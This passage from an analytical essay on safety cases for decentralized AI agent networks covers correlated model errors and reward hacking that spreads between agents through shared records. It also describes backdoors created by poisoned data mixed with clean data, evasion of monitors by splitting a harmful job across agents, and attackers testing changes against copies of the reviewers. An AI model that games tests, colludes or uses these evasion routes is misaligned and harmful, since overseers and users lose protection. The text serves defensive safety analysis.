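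A more practical solution is for the operators to found a company to sign on behalf of the network. The company would need contracts that entitle it to every operator's records, the authority to pause the agents, and enough money or insurance to pay for harm. The capture threshold would remain 30 if the company could only inspect the records and pause the agents. If it also held the keys for software updates, a court could easily identify the responsible party, but the threshold would fall to one.

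## Showing that failures do not happen together

At least thirty operators have to act together to force a change on the example network. This protects people only if the operators would not all make the same mistake. If all thirty check an update with the same model, and the model misses a flaw, their thirty approvals give no more protection than one. A safety case that counts operators, reviewers or monitors also has to show that they fail separately.

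### How a shared cause changes the sum

Suppose five reviewers examine every change to the network's software, and any one of them can reject it. Each misses 10% of harmful changes. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a given harmful change is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

Now suppose that each reviewer misses as many harmful changes as before, but a tenth of those misses have a shared cause. For example, all five might use the same scanning tool, which cannot detect a type of flaw that makes up 1% of harmful changes. All five would miss that type, and their other misses would coincide on fewer than one in 100,000 harmful changes. The group would let through about one harmful change in 100, a thousand times as many as in the first calculation.

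When several components fail together for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The hospital's two generators had this problem with their fuel tank. Five reviewers with a shared weakness are still ten times better than one, but most of the obvious ways to improve on them barely help.

| Arrangement | Harmful changes that every reviewer misses |
|---|---|
| Five reviewers, with a shared cause behind a tenth of their misses | 1% |
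| Ten such reviewers | 1% |
| Five reviewers who make half as many separate mistakes, with the same shared cause | 1% |
| Five reviewers, with a shared cause behind only a hundredth of their misses | 0.1% |

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers met this problem decades ago. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. Some safety systems compared just two versions. On Swedish railways, for example, the signals turned red if the two programs gave different results. Engineers hoped that people working separately would make different mistakes.

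Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

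Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed. The students' similar training at one university could not explain this, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analyzed all affected programs from both universities.

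Some parts of the task were difficult for everyone. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can give a wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. About half of the faults affected more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may catch individual slips more easily than shared misunderstandings. If so, the faults that remain after careful testing are the ones most likely to occur together.

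The experiment used one short program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some advocates of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed together, so a majority vote would have been right in all million cases. Knight and Leveson objected to reliability figures calculated by assuming independence, but did not claim that extra versions were useless.

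Few projects could afford 27 versions at the time. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions again, now that language models write programs cheaply. But if one model writes all the versions, they may share the same faults and fail together.

### Language models often choose the same wrong answer

Companies train their models on similar text with similar methods, so even models from different companies may not fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first, of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

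Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99.8% of the cases where both were wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. A network could therefore adopt two models that seem unrelated and gain almost no diversity.

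*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models. Its measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree just by being right. After this correction, the more capable models still made more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also found that models judge similar models leniently. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of those from a Llama model made by Meta. The Llama model was better, scoring 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test while the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. An operator who uses the shared base model to check that model's own work should expect it to be too lenient.

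*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. People often disagree about such questions too, so the result may not carry over to finding flaws in software.

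A vote can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the fifteen was right. This is a reason to let any single reviewer in a safety review stop a change until someone has investigated the objection. The disadvantage is false alarms. If fifteen reviewers each wrongly objected to 5% of harmless changes, independently of one another, 54% of harmless changes would draw at least one objection.

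### The 70 operators who use one base model

Kohli uses a standard formula to convert a panel into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

The correlation is 0 when two judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always make the same ones. It averaged 0.39 among Kohli's nine judges, which gives 2.2 effective votes. If all 100 operators in the example network used different models with this correlation, they would have about 2.5 effective votes. If the 70 with a common base model always made the same mistakes, the whole network would have about 1.4. These numbers depend on the task, but going from nine judges to 100 operators adds very little.

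The operators vote by stake, so it also matters which 70 use the same model. If all 70 are small, they have 33.2% of the votes, which is not enough to block a change. If they include the three large operators that share a cloud company, they have just over two-thirds and can pass a harmful change that their model fails to recognize. If they include all five of the largest operators, they have 86%. "70% of operators use one model" could describe all three cases, so a safety case should report those operators' share of the votes instead.

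Until tests show otherwise, a reviewer should count retrained versions of a base model as the same model, even if operators say that retraining it for their own purposes has made it different. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that two Llama models, one of which appears to be a version of the other that can also process images, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

### How cheating spreads between agents

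Agents with different faults at the start can still acquire each other's faults. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming task with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the test pass anyway, for example by writing the expected answer into its code.

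In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. An automatic check labeled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents that cheated wrote their own code rather than copying a teammate's word for word.

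Rejecting cheats was a weak defense in one experiment. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but agents could still read in the record how to do them, and a third of the agents that saw one there cheated anyway.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the proportion of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem nobody cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

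Several things limited it:

- When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds instead of 30%.
- Timing mattered in the teams. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if it already listed the cheat as accepted.
- Agents who had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem (70%). If a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had involved no cheat.
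- Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The last result suggests that a network could place resistant models between the others to stop cheating from spreading. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a safety case would need to test the exact models and tasks involved.

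If each operator in a decentralized network sets its own acceptance tests, the operator with the worst tests can label a cheat as accepted, and agents across the network can see that label. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests. In the example network, all 100 operators would have to meet that standard, or agents would have to ignore labels from those that did not.

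### Agents that check each other can also copy each other

Cutting every connection between agents would stop cheating from spreading, but would also stop agents from correcting one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of organizing small teams of agents, using 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. It also used records of the agents' work to estimate "error amplification", a measure of how much extra work coordination failures create.

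| Arrangement | How the agents work | Error amplification | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 1.0 | 47% |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and a program joins their answers without checking them | 17.2 | 37% |
| Decentralized | Agents discuss the task with one another and look for agreement | 7.8 | 48% |
| Centralized | A coordinator assigns the work and checks the results | 4.4 | 46% |

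Independent agents failed 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for a single agent, so the figure of 17.2 does not mean that they failed 17 times as many. Error amplification had no statistically significant effect on performance once Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for other measures of coordination. The decentralized teams completed slightly more tasks than the centralized ones, so the study is poor evidence that a network needs a central coordinator, though it is better evidence that separate agents need someone to check their work. The researchers controlled every agent in every team, so "decentralized" refers to which agents communicated with each other, and the results provide little evidence about divided ownership.

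A network can get some of both benefits by controlling what each agent sees. Worker agents could do a task without seeing other attempts at it, and separate reviewers could then check the results without knowing one another's verdicts. Hiding only the verdicts from the workers would not be enough. When Vaid removed the labels from the record but left the cheat in it, 74 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 when the labels were there.

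### Contributions that become harmful in combination

A shared fault can also enter through the training data, especially if anyone may contribute. Testing each contribution before adding it to the rest can miss the fault. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that data with almost no effect alone can create a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a particular word or phrase activates) once someone adds clean data.

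In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, so the original 5,000 made up less than 5% of the data. A model trained on this mix answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

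Their explanation is that the name Michael and the task of writing numbers always occur together in the 5,000 lists, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with the hidden behavior. The clean lists contain the same task without the behavior, so only the name sets the poisoned lists apart.

The effect also occurs with more dangerous traits. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of reward hacking, each paired with an instruction to reward hack. When they mixed in clean examples, the share of misaligned answers under that instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the model's behavior under ordinary instructions hardly changed.

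In an open network, an attacker could submit only the poisoned data and let honest contributors supply the clean data that activate it. If the resulting model became the shared base, the attacker's trigger phrase would work on 70 operators at once. The experiments used small models, and the effect needs a minimum number of poisoned examples and clean data of a similar kind. Still, a safety case can't rely on testing each contribution alone. Reviewers should also mix the contribution with clean data of the same type, train a small model on the mixture, and test its behavior. They would have to guess the trigger, but they could start with names and phrases that are common in one contributor's data and rare in everyone else's.

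### Diversity by design, and how to measure it

Advocates of decentralization can reply that a network can be designed for independence. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for ways that supposedly separate parts could fail together, then change the design to remove them. The example network could limit operators using the same base model to a combined third of the votes. It could also require every important change to pass a human reviewer and a program that checks mathematical proofs, as well as a language model. These three checks would probably share fewer weaknesses than three language models. A network has an advantage over a company here, because its operators already have their own machines and can choose their own suppliers.

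Showing that failures do not happen together is the best answer to the evidence above, but using models from different companies is not enough to prevent shared failures. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 models in five families, using simple detectors trained to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. When the two models came from different families, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the proportion of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of detector it rose slightly.

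Their formula explains why. If two reviewers miss harmful changes at rates *p* and *q*, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, then

chance that both miss = *pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

If two reviewers each miss 10% of problems and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, both will miss the same problem 4.2% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 3.3%, while halving each reviewer's miss rate at the original correlation reduces it to 2.0%. A network could therefore easily become less safe if it replaced a good reviewer with a worse one whose misses were less correlated with the other's.

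Correlations between pairs also do not show how often every member of a larger group fails at once, which is what matters most. Suppose three reviewers each miss ten harmful changes in 100, and any two of them have two misses in common. All three miss 2% of changes if every pair shares the same two misses, but at least one reviewer catches every change if each pair shares a different two. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations cannot distinguish these cases. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate that a standard statistical model based on the correlations predicted. Chen recommends measuring directly how often all the models fail together.

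| What to measure | How to measure it | What would count against the network |
|---|---|---|
| Joint misses | Plant harmful changes among ordinary ones and count those that every reviewer misses | A rate above the limit in the safety case |
| Shared errors when nobody knows the right answers | Ask two models separately about a statement and its opposite, and count the cases where both models accept both | Any substantial number, though a low one proves little because models can be wrong consistently |
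| Dependence on one model | Add up the votes of all operators who use it or a retrained version | More than a third of the votes |
| Spread of cheating | In a test copy, plant a cheat with one operator and compare agents who can see it with agents who cannot | More cheating among those who can see it |
| Poisoned contributions | Train small models with and without each contribution, mixed with clean data | A new behavior that appears only in the mixture |

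The number of planted changes limits how low a joint failure rate the first measurement can support. If reviewers face 300 planted changes and never all miss the same one, the result gives 95% confidence that their joint rate is below about 1%. Supporting the figure of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 planted changes. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly concluded at NASA that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that has to be extremely reliable. A safety case that needs such a low figure should include a protection that does not depend on reviewers.

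Planted changes are also easier to catch than a determined attacker's. If the reviewers use models that anyone can download, the attacker can try harmful changes on private copies until one passes them all. This would take about 100,000 attempts if the reviewers are independent and jointly miss one change in 100,000, but only about 100 with the shared cause. A computer could make even 100,000 attempts automatically. The red team that tests the network should therefore have copies of the same models and plenty of time. At least one reviewer should also use a method that outsiders cannot practice against, even though this means keeping part of an open network secret.

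## Showing that dangerous capability cannot be assembled or copied

Even if agents fail independently, they can still do harm by combining their abilities. One agent might be able to get past a bank's password check, while another has access to the bank's payment system. Neither can steal money alone, but a customer who hires both may be able to. A safety case that relies on the limits of each agent therefore has to show that no group of agents has dangerous capabilities. It also has to show that nobody can copy enough of the network to be dangerous and run it elsewhere, where no operator can refuse a request.

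### General ability from limited agents

Tomašev and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents that each fall well short of it. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Their reasons are mostly economic. The most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialists, and software sends each task to the agent that does it best. Standard protocols let agents from different companies find and use one another's skills. As it gets cheaper to connect agents, more of them will work together, perhaps before anyone has built safeguards.

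The change could be gradual or sudden. If someone released much better software for dividing up tasks, the same agents could suddenly do far more together. A network might not need a coordinator, since agents could buy skills from one another. People could also supply missing skills, for example by carrying out one step in a laboratory without knowing its purpose.

When Tomašev and colleagues wrote their paper, most models failed at least half of the software tasks that took a person three hours. In November 2026, METR reported that the best public models could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. A single model may therefore reach general intelligence before any network does. But a group can be more capable than its best member, however good that member is, so a safety case would still need to show that dangerous capability cannot be assembled from several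 models.

The main sign of a patchwork AGI would be that groups of agents routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, in a wide enough range of fields. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest watching for new kinds of ability, sudden jumps in ability, and an "intelligence core", a stable group of agents that exchange a lot of information. The operators of the example network could look for all of these signs, but any of them can be misleading.

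| Sign | What the operators could measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Groups solve what no member can | Scores on a fixed set of tasks, for single agents and for groups | A group may do better only because it used more computing |
| New partnerships bring new abilities | The kinds of task that some group completed for the first time that month | New customers may simply have asked for new things |
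| A stable core forms | Which agents exchange the most work, month after month | An ordinary supplier and customer look the same, and an agent can return under a new name |
| Ability jumps while a group gathers resources | Computing bought by agents that work together | Agents may learn to stay just below a known limit |

To deal with the last problem, Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping some of the limits secret and changing them. They also accept that there may be no clear moment when a patchwork AGI arrives, in which case the trend matters more than any single threshold.

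### Why testing each agent is not enough

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden result together even if neither can reach it alone. The proof needs only three capabilities. In the bank example, they are getting past the password check, using the payment system, and committing the theft, which requires the other two.

People often look for danger by drawing a map with an arrow from each ability to whatever it makes possible. The theft would not appear on such a map, because neither of the other two abilities leads to it by itself. The proof shows that checking agents separately, however carefully, cannot guarantee that a group of them is safe. The example is deliberately simple, though, and the proof doesn't show how often real agents combine in this way.

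Monitoring has the same weakness. Suppose a customer who wants to steal a company's files divides the job into three requests, all of which system administrators make every day, and sends each to a different operator. The customer asks one for a list of the company's computers, another for a program that tests passwords, and the third for a program that compresses files and sends them to a new address.

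If one agent did all three jobs, its monitor would see the whole plan but might still fail to work out what the pieces were for. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that dividing the work between agents creates a different difficulty, because each agent's monitor sees only one piece.

If an operator claims that its agents have no connection to anyone else's, the safety case needs evidence that the agents cannot communicate, not just that they were designed not to. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents coordinated with one another before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Agents may also organize themselves once they can communicate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which agents told to consider what the others might do settled into stable roles that nobody had assigned.

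However, groups do not always outperform their members. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that models with nearly the same general ability can differ by up to 11 points as teammates, and cites evidence that a team can hold back its most expert member. Individual agents' scores are therefore a poor guide to which groups are dangerous.

Developers can also train agents to work well in groups. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes agents rewarded for what the group achieved. They shared a message board, where they posted results, asked one another for useful data and built on each other's work. Larger groups did better, although the model stayed the same size. An evaluator who tested one such agent would learn little about what fifty could do. *Avalon-M1* also warns that when a group's performance depends on its size, more capable agents may have a reason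 to seize resources in order to grow.

This last danger concerns a group's goals as well as its capabilities. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) discusses the possibility of simpler systems accidentally forming a "super-agent" with goals that none of its members has. Testers should therefore check not only whether the agents complete the task but also what they do without being asked.

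### Choosing which groups to test

Tomašev and colleagues recommend attacking and testing whole groups of agents, but they don't explain how to choose the groups. The example network has 161,700 possible groups of three operators and about 75 million groups of five. Testing every group of three, one at a time for an hour each, would take about 18 years.

Many of these tests would be nearly identical. Two operators whose agents have the same model, tools and permissions can usually stand in for each other. If the agents in the example network fall into 12 kinds, there are 66 pairs of kinds, 220 groups of three and 495 groups of four. Testing all 781 groups would take about a month. The testers must account for permissions when they sort agents into kinds, because an agent that can open hospital records differs from one that can't, even if both run on the same model.

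Testers can then choose groups in several ways:

- They can work backward from a harm. If an attack needs five abilities, they list which kinds of agent have each one and test the smallest groups that have all five.
- They can look at the network's records and test the agents that already work together most.
- They can pick some groups at random, in case the dangerous combination is one that nobody has thought of.
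- They can test large groups, including many agents of the same kind, because *Avalon-M1* shows that numbers alone can make a difference.

If a group of 20 agents fails a test, this doesn't show that every smaller group would fail as well. The 20 agents contain 1,140 groups of three, and one of those groups might have succeeded without the distraction of the other 17 agents.

The tests should be harmless. The group of agents can attack the testers' own copy of a company's network, and for biological attacks the testers can replace the dangerous organism with a safe one that poses similar problems. The testers should also include a task that they know the group can do, but only by cooperating, because if the agents fail it, something is wrong with the test.

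### The budget, and what a failure to find danger shows

A group of agents that succeeds once in 200 attempts will probably look harmless in a short test. If the testers allow it ten attempts, they have a 95% chance of seeing no success, but an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has a 99% chance of at least one. The testers should therefore match or exceed a serious attacker's computing, time, number of attempts, tools and help from human experts. The agents should also have the best coordination software available, since an attacker would use it.

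Testing at several budgets helps. Suppose a group completes 2% of its practice tasks with $100 of computing, 10% with $1,000 and 30% with $10,000. If it never succeeds at the dangerous task with $1,000, that should not reassure the testers, because its ability is still rising quickly with the budget. Single agents should get the same total budget as the group, so that testers can tell whether an improvement came from cooperation or from extra computing.

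Testers learn more if they record how far each group gets, not only whether it succeeds. When NIST, the American standards agency, tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it counted the tasks in which the model reached each milestone toward a working attack. A group that reaches the second-to-last milestone needs only a slightly better member to succeed.

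The meaning of a negative result depends on how the testers chose the groups. As with planted changes, if 300 randomly chosen groups of three all fail, probably fewer than about 1% of such groups would succeed. But 1% of the 161,700 possible groups is about 1,600 dangerous ones, and an attacker needs to find only one. Tests that work backward from a harm are better evidence of safety against an intelligent attacker, because they try the combinations the attacker would try first. But they give no percentage, and they cover only the abilities that someone thought to list.

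The safety case should make a limited claim, such as "no group that the red team selected completed the attack with $100,000 of computing and a month of expert help". The claim should also name the coordination software used, and it should expire when better software appears or a new model, tool or permission enters the network. The operators can begin the next round of testing with the groups that came closest to completing the attack.

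### Making a copy less capable than the network

An attacker who can copy the whole network doesn't need to assemble a dangerous group inside it. Goertzel argues that a copy of Hyperon would be weaker than the original because it would lack the network's shared knowledge, other agents and constant improvement. But a state might be able to rebuild enough of those advantages, so in his sequel he proposes a stronger barrier, which he calls cryptographic laterality.

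Hyperon has an ability that exists only in the whole network. Its logic engine gets better at choosing its next step by learning from past successes, and what it learns about reasoning in biology differs from what it learns in finance or software. Goertzel expects that merging these lessons will produce much better general rules than those from any one field. Someone who copied only the biology machines would get a less capable system.

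The safety case must show that the reasoning needs many machines and doesn't just pass through them. A record might list fifty machines that contributed to a conclusion even though one did all the essential work. Reviewers could test this by disconnecting groups of machines and seeing whether the network still reaches the conclusion. If it does, a thief wouldn't need those machines either.

A thief could also ignore the machines and copy the merged rules. Goertzel therefore wants to split the rules by *secret sharing*, a method of dividing information into pieces that reveal nothing until someone combines enough of them. He would do the same with the history from which the network learned the rules, since a thief could use it to learn them again.

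The network still has to use the rules without putting them back together. In *secure multiparty computation*, several machines calculate a result from their separate pieces without learning what the others hold. In Goertzel's design, the result is only the next action, such as sending a question to a particular machine, requesting a premise, giving less weight to a source, or refusing the task. No file contains the intelligence, so he describes it as "an event that the network, as a totality, performs".

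Goertzel argues that this protection need not make the network much less intelligent, because there are many good ways to choose the next step, and a designer can pick one of the best that is also hard to steal. But nobody has yet shown that such a method exists for Hyperon, and Goertzel says he is just getting started on the mathematics.

### A small example of secret sharing

Suppose the rules consist of a single number, 6, the weight the network gives to a pattern it learned from biology. Three machines must each hold a share of this number, so that any two shares are enough to recover it but one alone gives no information about it. The arithmetic uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and wraps around like a clock, so 0 follows 10, and 10 + 4 is 3.

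A computer picks a random number, say 4. It gives the first machine 6 + 4, which is 10. It adds 4 again for the second machine, which gets 3, and again for the third, which gets 7. Then it deletes the 6 and the 4.

If the first two machines compare their pieces, they can see that each step adds 4, because going from 10 to 3 around the circle takes four places. Subtracting 4 from the first machine's 10 gives the secret, 6. But the first machine can't work this out from its 10 alone, because the secret could be 6 with steps of 4, 9 with steps of 1, and so on. All eleven numbers from 0 to 10 are equally likely.

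The machines can also calculate with numbers that none of them holds. Suppose they share a second weight, 2, from chemistry, with a random step of 5. Each machine adds its two pieces together.

| Machine | Piece of the biology weight (6) | Piece of the chemistry weight (2) | Sum of the two pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 7 | 6 | 2 |

The sums are also pieces of a shared number. Moving from 6 to 4 takes nine steps around the circle, and moving nine steps back from 6 gives 8, which equals 6 + 2. The machines have found the combined score for one possible step of reasoning by revealing only their sums, which do not show how much of the 8 came from biology. In a real system, they would compare the scores of many possible steps and reveal only which one ranked first. Multiplying and comparing shared numbers usually requires the machines to exchange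 messages, which makes the method slow.

In this example, any two dishonest machines could recover the 6 by pooling their original pieces. The example network could require many more pieces. If each of the 100 operators held one piece and 67 pieces were needed to use the rules, a thief would have to corrupt 67 operators, but the rules would stop working if 34 operators went offline. A thief might also break into one operator a month, so the network should regularly replace all the pieces with new ones that can't be combined with the old ones.

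A flaw in software that all 100 operators use to protect their pieces could still expose every piece at once.

### What a thief could still assemble

Goertzel recognizes that hiding the rules isn't enough if the rest of the network is dangerous without them. He therefore proposes a condition that covers everything a thief could take or rebuild:

capability of anything extractable < danger level < capability of the whole network

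The danger level is the level of capability at which a separate system could contribute to a catastrophe. The safety case must specify the thief's budget, the time available and the dangerous tasks, or "extractable" has no clear meaning. For the example network, it might assume a thief with $10 million, one year and ten corrupt operators.

A thief who corrupted ten operators would already have most of the code, because it is public. If the 70 operators with the same base model each hold a full copy, the thief can steal it by corrupting any one of them. Ten of the 100 pieces of the rules would be worthless to the thief, who would also get whatever knowledge and records the ten operators could read. If the base model alone is above the danger level, splitting the rules will not prevent the theft of a dangerous capability.

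The thief can also add parts from elsewhere, including the best downloadable model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI put the gap between open models and the best closed ones at four to seven months. The thief will therefore be able to assemble better systems over time, even if nobody steals anything more. A network that met Goertzel's condition in January might fail it by the end of the year without changing.

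The operators can test the condition by giving a red team the same budget, the same ten operators and any public model. After a year, the red team would hand over its best copy, and reviewers would test it on the same dangerous tasks they use for groups of agents. They should set a separate danger level for each harm, because a copy that is harmless in one field could be catastrophic in another, as in Goertzel's example of the deadly virus.

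### Ways around the protection

Goertzel considers imitation the main remaining attack. Someone could record the choices the network makes and train another model to make the same ones, a method called *distillation*. Secret sharing doesn't prevent this, because the network has to reveal its choices to use them.

Suppose the protected rules determine only one in a thousand of the steps that the example network's systems take. At ten steps a second, a single dishonest operator would still see 864 of these steps a day, or about 315,000 a year, and ten dishonest operators would collect more than three million a year. Whether that is enough to imitate the rules depends on how complicated they are and how quickly they change. Goertzel suggests limiting the number of requests, checking them for suspicious patterns, and making the rules depend on fresh information so that old recordings lose their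 value. But strict limits will also slow down honest operators.

Closed laboratories already face this problem. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's model Fable, and Forkast reports that Anthropic had made public accusations of its own. The Decoder suggests that this kind of training, called distillation, may explain why Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. If so, imitators mainly copy the abilities a system displays, and a network could protect its most dangerous ones by rarely using them. The accusation is poor evidence for this explanation, though, because a model can be weak at hacking for many other reasons.

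An attacker may not need a copy. Operators entitled to use the rules can use them for something harmful, and joint computation will work as reliably for them as for anyone else. The protection therefore depends on who may authorize a request and on whether the network screens requests for danger. Goertzel would require more operators to approve riskier requests, but an attacker who can create fake operators can use them to give that approval.

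Leaks can also come from ordinary mistakes, such as a programmer forgetting to delete a debugging log of the kind Goertzel warns about. Besides checking the mathematics, reviewers should therefore search the machines for readable copies and examine the backups, testing tools and accounts of former staff.

The network is also most vulnerable to theft when it is new. It has few machines and little experience to learn from, so the whole isn't much better than its parts, and a thief who takes a copy can let it learn on its own. If the developers train the first version of the rules on one computer and split them afterward, anyone who had access to that computer may already have a complete copy, which later protections can't take back. The developers should state in the safety case when the network will meet the condition, and keep its capability below the danger level until then.

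### A safeguard that travels with the copy

Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, and tried to make the weights themselves less dangerous. The company publishes its models' weights, so it can't rely on a thief lacking part of the system.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot's model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company did not want to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

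Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two. Each model received the source code of a real program with a recently disclosed flaw, such as the core of the Linux operating system, along with the finished program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

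| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The extra training raised the score by 57 points, and the cuts then lowered it by less than ten, about a sixth of the gain. As Maier says, 81% is still high for a model that anyone can download. Hacking skill seems to depend largely on programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

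Even so, the safeguard has an advantage over training a model to refuse. Users can quickly remove refusals from an open model because the dangerous knowledge is still there. To restore the skills that Moonshot left out, someone has to find suitable material and train the model again. Plenty of people could do that, since much of the material is public, but it takes more work than removing refusals.

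| | Splitting the rules | Removing dangerous training material |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects against | Copies that leave the network | Misuse of every copy, inside the network or outside |
| When it stops working | When someone imitates, leaks or rebuilds the rules | When someone trains the missing skills back in |
| Evidence so far | A written proposal | A measured reduction of 9.5 points |

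A network could use both. If its base model were weak at hacking, the parts a thief stole would be more likely to stay below the danger level. But an operator with a specialist security agent could restore the skill to the network, and only a test of the two agents together would show how much of it had returned.

### When the parts are safe and the whole is not

The condition against copying requires every extractable part to be below the danger level, but it also places the whole network above that level. Suppose the danger level for a cyberattack is 100 on some scale, the best copy anyone could make scores 60, and the whole network scores 300. The operators would have a strong argument that theft is not a serious risk, but they would also have shown that the network has three times the capability needed to cause a catastrophe.

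Such a safety case must show that the network is trustworthy or that people can control it, because it can't rely on the system being unable to do the harm. The evidence about voting, halting, monitoring and independent failures therefore matters more than it would for a weaker network. Widening the gap in capability between the network and its parts would help protect against theft, but it would also make any mistake in that evidence more dangerous.

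Goertzel wants a network that can do things none of its parts can do. This property also makes patchwork AGI hard to detect, because testing the parts does not show what the whole network can do. If a reviewer accepts that a stolen piece would be harmless because the ability exists only in the whole, they should not accept tests of separate pieces as evidence that the whole is safe.

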